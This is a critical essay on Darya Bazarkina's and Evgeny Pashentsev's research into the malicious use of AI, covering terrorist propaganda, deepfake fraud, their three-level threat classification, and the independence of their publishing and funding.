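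In its PDF, Bazarkina and Pashentsev list her employers as RANEPA and St Petersburg State University and do not mention the Institute of Europe. The journal must have updated the web page later, so that page is not evidence that she had joined the Institute by March 2019. In his introduction of November 2021, Pashentsev calls her a leading researcher there, which is better evidence of her affiliation.

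### Social engineering and the 2024 monograph

Bazarkina wrote a chapter on terrorists' current and future malicious use of AI for *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), and returned to the subject in the 2024 monograph, where she organises the threat around social engineering. Security specialists use this term for manipulating people into doing something or giving away confidential information. She prefers the security engineer Ross Anderson's broader definition, which includes getting people to believe false public information. That definition also covers disinformation and terrorist propaganda.

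This lets her connect AI with her older work on propaganda, but it also makes the category very broad. It covers both stealing a password and publishing a manifesto, and evidence that terrorists use AI for one is little evidence that they use it for the other.

Her best argument is that AI could speed up recruitment. A human recruiter needs time to get to know someone and find out what is missing from their life, such as a marriage, recognition or a stable job, before promising it to them. AI could shorten this process by analysing the person's online behaviour and generating a persona likely to appeal to them, and it could do this for several people at once. Bazarkina thinks this might fundamentally change recruitment, but she gives no example of it happening.

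She also argues that drones might attract people who hesitate to die for a cause. A remote attacker may feel less personal responsibility, and propaganda could promote certain success instead of martyrdom. Part of her support is a commentary about soldiers and automated decisions, so applying it to terrorists is a guess.

In her conclusion, she finds that interest in AI as a propaganda tool is found mainly among far-right and quasi-religious groups, two of her three branches of terrorism. The evidence includes:

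- thousands of Twitter bots that Islamic State created in 2015 to spread propaganda, raise money and drown out opponents
- Telegram bots through which supporters of al-Qaeda and Islamic State gave access to propaganda archives
- similar bots that neo-Nazis used to recruit and to publicise events
- appeals in 2021 for programmers and media specialists, from Islamic State supporters and a media group linked to al-Qaeda

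Much of this shows an interest in automation more than in AI, because a bot that sends out files or reacts to keywords can run on simple rules. The appeals for programmers show that the groups wanted technical skills, but Bazarkina calls one such appeal only indirect evidence of attention to AI. The book came out in December 2024, but its dated examples stop in 2021, before ChatGPT made language models widely available.

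She writes that far-left groups have less money and fewer unofficial contacts in government and technology companies, and are becoming a kind of "Luddites", after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. She cites no source for the comparison of money and contacts, but her conclusion mentions attacks on mobile phone masts during the pandemic, which she links to conspiracy theories on the far left. In *The Threat of the Far-Left and Anarchist Terrorism in the EU*, she also finds that far-left and anarchist terrorists overwhelmingly attack property. But attacking property doesn't imply a lack of interest in AI, and elsewhere in the monograph she reports hostility to 5G on the far right too.

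Her sample may also be skewed. Many of her examples come from MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors extremist media, and the MEMRI reports she cites cover jihadist and neo-Nazi channels. If nobody looked as closely at far-left channels, she would find fewer examples there. The difference she describes may well be real, but a fair test would need to search all three branches in a similar way.

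### What terrorists have done with AI

Evidence of actual use has grown since then. In March 2025 an account supporting Islamic State released an AI-generated video. *Technology Evolves the Tactics*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, gives the video as an example of generative AI in the group's propaganda networks.

Translation is a less dramatic use of AI, but possibly a more important one. *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how the Indonesian militant Aman Abdurrahman built his reputation in the early 2010s by translating Arabic extremist texts in prison. His translations inspired many Indonesians to pledge allegiance to Islamic State. Generative AI makes this slow work much faster, which is useful to recruiters even without deepfakes.

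Researchers disagree about how serious these threats are. In 2021 two United Nations bodies, UNCCT and UNICRI, warned that terrorists tend to adopt new technologies early and that AI was no exception. Siboni and Tsipsis (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations*, go further and call cyber capabilities and AI central to how terrorist and guerrilla organisations operate. But they treat the two together, and a group can be good at hacking without using AI much.

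*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives a more cautious view. It covers propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and attack planning. It concludes that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient, accessible and extensive, but finds limited evidence of a fundamental change in terrorism or a significant gain in operational capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts a cumulative rather than revolutionary effect.

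This fits part of what Pashentsev wrote in 2021. He listed eight possible advantages of AI in psychological operations and judged that only two had been achieved: the volume of information and the speed of producing and spreading it. Greater believability and stronger emotional impact, he wrote, were still in development. The technology has improved a great deal since, but the clearest benefits to terrorists still seem to be volume and speed. That supports Bazarkina's expectation that terrorists would adopt AI as it became cheaper, but gives much less support to the claim of a qualitatively new level of threat.

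Her own recent work has moved towards generative AI. In *Right-Wing Terrorism in the European Union*, which cites research from 2025, Bazarkina reports growing use of generative AI in political propaganda and expects right-wing terrorists to use it increasingly often. She relies on Europol reports and media coverage. She also finds that right-wing attacks in the EU have become less frequent and less deadly while the movement's social base has grown. So far, more AI propaganda has not come with more attacks. The propaganda may still be helping the movement gain supporters, but to show that, she would need to separate its effect from the other reasons people join.

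## What has the collaboration with Evgeny Pashentsev produced?

Evgeny Pashentsev is a historian at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. He also directs the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting (ICSPSC), which began in March 2002. He and Bazarkina have worked together since at least 2010, when ICSPSC published her book on the Red Army Faction. In recent years they have worked together mainly on the malicious use of AI, especially against the BRICS countries. Pashentsev supplied the central theoretical idea, a three-level classification of threats, and Bazarkina has helped apply it to particular countries.

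### How the partnership developed

The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting (ICSPSC) published two more of Bazarkina's books, in 2013 and 2014. Her earliest joint publication with Pashentsev listed by the Institute of Europe is a 2012 collection about the United States, Syria and Iran. In 2015 they wrote *Communication and Terrorism* with two Serbian scholars, again for ICSPSC. She used Pashentsev's definition of strategic communication in her 2017 dissertation. By 2024 she coordinated ICSPSC's research on communication management and strategic communication, according to the contributor notes in its *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024).

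Bazarkina and Pashentsev may have met at work. When they began working together, Bazarkina had posts at Lomonosov Moscow State University and at RANEPA's Communication Management Centre. Pashentsev's note in the 2024 report lists mainly his current posts, so it doesn't show whether he worked at either place. Their only shared employer on record is St Petersburg State University. Their 2024 article on how the United States, the EU and China regulate malicious AI lists them both in the university's faculty of international relations. Bazarkina's earlier post there had ended in 2020, so she must have returned.

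In 2019 Pashentsev and colleagues from several countries formed Research MUAI, a group that studies how the malicious use of AI threatens psychological security. He coordinates it and Bazarkina is a member. By November 2021 its members had published more than 40 articles in indexed journals, by Pashentsev's count. From 2021 to 2023 he also led the Russian side of a project on Northeast Asia. Vietnam's Academy of Social Sciences shared the cost with the Russian Foundation for Basic Research.

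That project produced two surveys of experts. Nineteen people from ten countries answered the first, in 2021, and 25 from twelve countries the second, a year later. Bazarkina and four younger colleagues helped Pashentsev find experts for the first survey. The organisers chose whom to ask, so the answers can show which threats these specialists took seriously but not what experts in general believe.

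Bazarkina also worked with students, editing two collections of seminar papers on the malicious use of AI in 2021 and 2022. The first has the same regional focus as the Vietnamese-Russian project. Three of the younger colleagues who had helped with the survey, Yuri Kolotaev, Ekaterina Mikhalevich and Darya Matyashova, later wrote book chapters with her and Pashentsev.

### Articles and books

In a 2020 article in *Russia in Global Affairs*, Bazarkina and Pashentsev predicted that the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) would face increasingly intense psychological attacks through AI. They recommended a joint working group of technical specialists and social scientists. BRICS had expanded to ten members by the time of the 2024 report.

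Their best case, from an election in Delhi, shows how quickly a campaign tool can become a threat to the people who introduced it. In February 2020 India's ruling party altered a video of a local leader, Manoj Tiwari, so that he appeared to speak English and Haryanvi, a regional language, and sent the results to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups. When someone else made a Haryanvi video of Tiwari with different content, the party condemned the use of the technology without its consent.

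A Chinese example is weaker. Tencent withdrew two chatbots in 2017 after one of them called the Communist Party corrupt and incompetent. Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't accuse the developers of doing this on purpose, but they worry that hostile users could deliberately train a bot to say such things. That is a real technical risk, but whether criticism of a ruling party harms a country's psychological security is a political question.

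A second article, in 2021, was about the strategic communication of BRICS itself. Bazarkina and Pashentsev concluded that one of the group's main messages is that developing countries under pressure from Western institutions can still take part in the world economy. In 2022 they wrote a chapter on political institutions and the malicious use of AI for *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Industry*, a Routledge book edited by Damian Bielicki.

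The largest product of the group is *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security*, which Pashentsev edited. It has 25 chapters by 23 contributors from eleven countries. Bazarkina wrote the chapter on terrorists alone and four others with Pashentsev:

- BRICS countries
- China, also with Mikhalevich and Matyashova
- Japan, also with Kolotaev and Matyashova
- Latin America

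The Diplomatic Academy's *Under the editorship of the Chief Researcher* (2023), an announcement from Pashentsev's employer, calls the handbook the first comprehensive study of its subject. The handbook does cover a wide range, but Bazarkina, Pashentsev or both wrote or co-wrote 12 of its 25 chapters, including seven that Pashentsev wrote alone.

### Three levels of threat

The classification belongs to Pashentsev. He set it out in a chapter of the handbook that he wrote alone, and again in his introduction to the 2024 report. Bazarkina and Pashentsev had already used it in their 2020 article, where they referred readers to his earlier work. The levels are:

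1. Antisocial groups deliberately spread a false picture of AI, either frightening or too hopeful. They don't need to use AI to do it.
2. Someone uses AI to do harm, for example by attacking infrastructure, but influencing the public is not the main aim.
3. Someone uses AI mainly to damage or control what people think and feel.

A campaign can combine levels. Pashentsev assigns a terrorist drone attack on a crowd to level two, because the panic is a side effect. If the terrorists also run a large information campaign around the attack, perhaps with AI, he moves the threat to level three. He places a deepfake used to deceive one person between levels two and three, because its psychological effect is brief and serves another purpose, such as theft.

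Sorting by level is more useful than the earlier sorting by speed or damage, because the levels call for different responses. Engineers can protect a power station, for example, but can do little about a false rumour. Pashentsev also has good reason to study the tools together, since a campaign that combines bots, deepfakes and forecasting may have more effect than any of them used alone.

But false stories about AI don't fit Pashentsev's own definition of malicious use, which requires someone to use AI. The numbering is also misleading, because a higher level isn't necessarily more harmful. He calls psychological attack the "highest" level because reliable control of an enemy's mind would make the other methods secondary, but he accepts that the other levels could lead to catastrophe, including a world war.

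### The Russia chapter

Bazarkina co-wrote five of the ten country chapters in the 2024 report, all with Pashentsev. They cover Brazil, China, India, South Africa and Russia. The evidence in the chapter on Russia, their own country, varies greatly from level to level.

When they discuss false pictures of AI, they worry mainly that someone might exploit the fear of losing work. They cite a late 2022 survey by the education company GeekBrains of more than 2,000 Russians aged 18 to 55. Of these, 60% knew what AI was, but only 14% of that group fully trusted it, and 58% feared that it might take their jobs. They also mention a voice actors' union that proposed that parliament regulate synthetic voices after two audiobook services began using them.

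None of this shows manipulation. The voice actors had an obvious interest in asking for rules, and workers can fear automation without anyone prompting them. A more plausible case is a news outlet that compared a 2020 law on AI experiments in Moscow to an electronic concentration camp. But the outlet was exaggerating a real privacy problem, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev themselves warn that companies could misuse the personal data.

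Among harmful uses with another main aim, Bazarkina and Pashentsev concentrate on fraud. Phishing, in which criminals use fake messages or websites to obtain money or data, grew quickly. Russia's communications regulator removed or blocked more than 7,200 phishing sites and similar resources in the first quarter of 2023, up from no more than 2,000 a year earlier. In a survey by the security company Avast, 72% of respondents reported phishing calls in 2021, up from 56% in 2020. Bazarkina and Pashentsev take the survey as a sign that criminals master AI quickly, but phishing doesn't require AI, and neither the survey nor the regulator's count measures how often criminals used it.

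In 2020, Bazarkina and Pashentsev described about thirty fake websites offering child benefits and added that there was no information yet that the fraudsters were using AI. They repeated the example in 2024 but left out that caveat.

They do describe a clear case of AI fraud. In September 2021 criminals made a deepfake of Oleg Tinkov, the founder of Tinkoff Bank, promising bonuses to investors. Viewers who followed the link had to give their name, email address and phone number. In another scheme, a Telegram bot that supposedly ran on ChatGPT's code offered to find intimate photographs of anyone the user chose. It charged 399 or 990 roubles and delivered nothing. The criminals behind the bot mostly exploited a false idea of what AI could do, so this case arguably belongs to level one as well.

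The strongest example of a psychological attack is a fake address by Vladimir Putin that some Russian radio and television stations broadcast on 5 June 2023. In it, he appeared to announce mobilisation and martial law in three regions. The address used a deepfake, reached a mass audience and could have caused panic during a war, so it fits level three. In another case, in 2021, attackers targeted the chatbot of Gosuslugi, Russia's online portal for public services, and used it to spread falsehoods about the coronavirus and threaten vaccinated people with death.

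Two other cases are much more doubtful. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that Google would rank the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik lower in its results. Bazarkina and Pashentsev treat this as malicious use of AI, although someone who regards the outlets as propaganda would call it moderation. They also seem unsure which level it belongs to, placing it at level two "or higher" in 2020 and at level three in 2024.

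The other doubtful case is an American campaign video from 2020 in which a deepfake Putin tells voters that the United States will destroy its own democracy. The group RepresentUs made it to get people to check their voter registration, and ended it with a notice that the footage was not real. Bazarkina and Pashentsev object that the video reinforced a stereotype of Russia's leader. That may be true, but an unflattering portrayal openly labelled as fake is closer to satire than to deception.

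### Who decides what is a distortion?

Claims about job losses show how hard it is to apply level one. In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev cited forecasts that at least 30% of jobs would disappear within two to three decades, and a World Bank estimate that technology threatened more than 65% of jobs in developing countries. They used these figures to explain why fear of unemployment would make a terrorist crisis harder to manage. But in his 2024 introduction, Pashentsev gave "horror stories" about robots soon putting everybody out of work as an example of a harmful false picture of AI.

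Later in the same introduction, he repeats the World Bank figure and adds a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. He notes that the catastrophic forecasts have not come true, but expects unemployment to worsen sharply as AI improves and becomes cheaper. In the Russian International Affairs Council's 2026 *BRICS Strategic Communication Is on the Rise*, he lists mass unemployment from automation as a medium-term risk.

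These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can reject the claim that all jobs will soon disappear and still expect many to go over twenty years. But Pashentsev doesn't say how pessimistic a forecast must be before it becomes a distortion. An honest economist and a manipulator could also publish the same forecast, and telling them apart would require knowing who spread it, what they wanted and whether they believed it.

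Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't always look for that evidence. In 2020 they cited a speech by the investor George Soros as an example of this kind of threat. Soros had warned at Davos that AI could help China's government consolidate totalitarian control. They didn't examine whether the warning was accurate, which they surely needed to do before calling it a false picture of AI.

I think the category is worth keeping only if it is narrowed to false claims spread by people who know the claims are false. Otherwise, a government could treat a trade union or a privacy campaign as a threat to national security. This test would also work for exaggerated promises about AI, which Pashentsev rightly includes because they can mislead investors and officials.

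### Publication, funding and politics

ICSPSC has published Bazarkina's early books, the seminar collections, the expert surveys and the 2024 report. Pashentsev directs the centre, was the report's general editor, and wrote its introduction and conclusion. This leaves little room for an editor with the authority to reject work.

Pashentsev thanks academics and policy specialists in Latvia, Japan, India and the United States for editing parts of the report, including the chapters on China, India and South Africa. He names no editor for the Brazil or Russia chapters. Most of these editors had also contributed to the handbook, so they were more colleagues than independent referees. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, he counts ten authors from three countries. Eight work or study in Russia, one in Belarus and one in China,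 so the chapters on the other eight BRICS countries have no local author.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev both work for Russian state institutions, and state foundations have paid for several of their projects. These ties don't make their findings wrong or change the quality of their evidence on fraud. They matter more when the two decide which governments count as malicious. In the Russia chapter, the foreign threats come from the United States, its allies and Ukraine's side of the war. US accusations of Russian interference in the 2016 election appear only as background to the measures against RT and Sputnik.

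Pashentsev's framing is openly political. He describes NATO as a threat to all mankind and BRICS as a possible alternative to Western hegemony, though he acknowledges that BRICS countries have serious social conflicts and could also misuse AI. In his introduction to the second expert survey, he blamed NATO's eastward advance for provoking the war in Ukraine.

This outlook affects the analysis. He attributes fear of AI in the West largely to distrust of governments and big companies. He and Bazarkina discuss how someone might manipulate fear of AI in Russia, where only a small minority in the GeekBrains survey fully trusted AI, but they don't ask whether Russians distrust their institutions.

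The work with outside publishers deserves more weight. Palgrave and Routledge have no evident tie to ICSPSC, and the handbook includes a chapter by Sergei Samoilenko and Inna Suvorova on both American and Russian deception campaigns. Bazarkina and Pashentsev also published an article on Islamic State propaganda in the *Journal of Political Marketing* in 2021. Pashentsev was on that journal's editorial board by 2024, so the journal may be less independent than it looks.

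Other researchers cite their work. *The UAE and Iran in the BRICS's Strategic Communication* names their 2021 article as one of only two Russian works on strategic communication and BRICS. A Russian article on AI in the BRICS political agenda, *Технологии искусственного интеллекта в политической повестке BRICS*, lists their 2020 article among its references. These citations show that people in a small field know the work, but they don't assess it. There seems to be no independent review of the handbook or the 2024 report, and so no outside test of the three levels.

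### Work in 2025 and 2026

The partnership has continued with a project on BRICS strategic communication, funded by the Russian Science Foundation. Research MUAI and the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow planned the project's first conference for 31 October 2025. Pashentsev was co-chair with Ji Miao of China Foreign Affairs University, and Bazarkina sat on the programme committee. A second conference, in December, was about the role of AI. In February 2026 ICSPSC published a survey of 57 experts from 25 countries, three times as many people as in the first survey, in 2021.

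The *Information letter* from the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which invited speakers to the October conference, lists Bazarkina as a leading researcher at both the Institute of Europe and St Petersburg State University. The previous firm date for her post at the Institute of Europe was ten months earlier. The letter doesn't mention RANEPA, where the 2024 report still called her a full professor. The Diplomatic Academy's undated *Subconference Programme* lists her as a chief researcher at St Petersburg State University. It also lists her and Pashentsev as moderators of a session, and includes her talk on malicious AI in political struggles.

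Two of the conference's aims relate to her earlier research. One was to judge how well "communication provision", the central term of her dissertation, supports counter-terrorism in a new group of states, the BRICS countries. The other was to develop a way to measure whether strategic communication works, as she had proposed for EU counter-terrorism in 2017.
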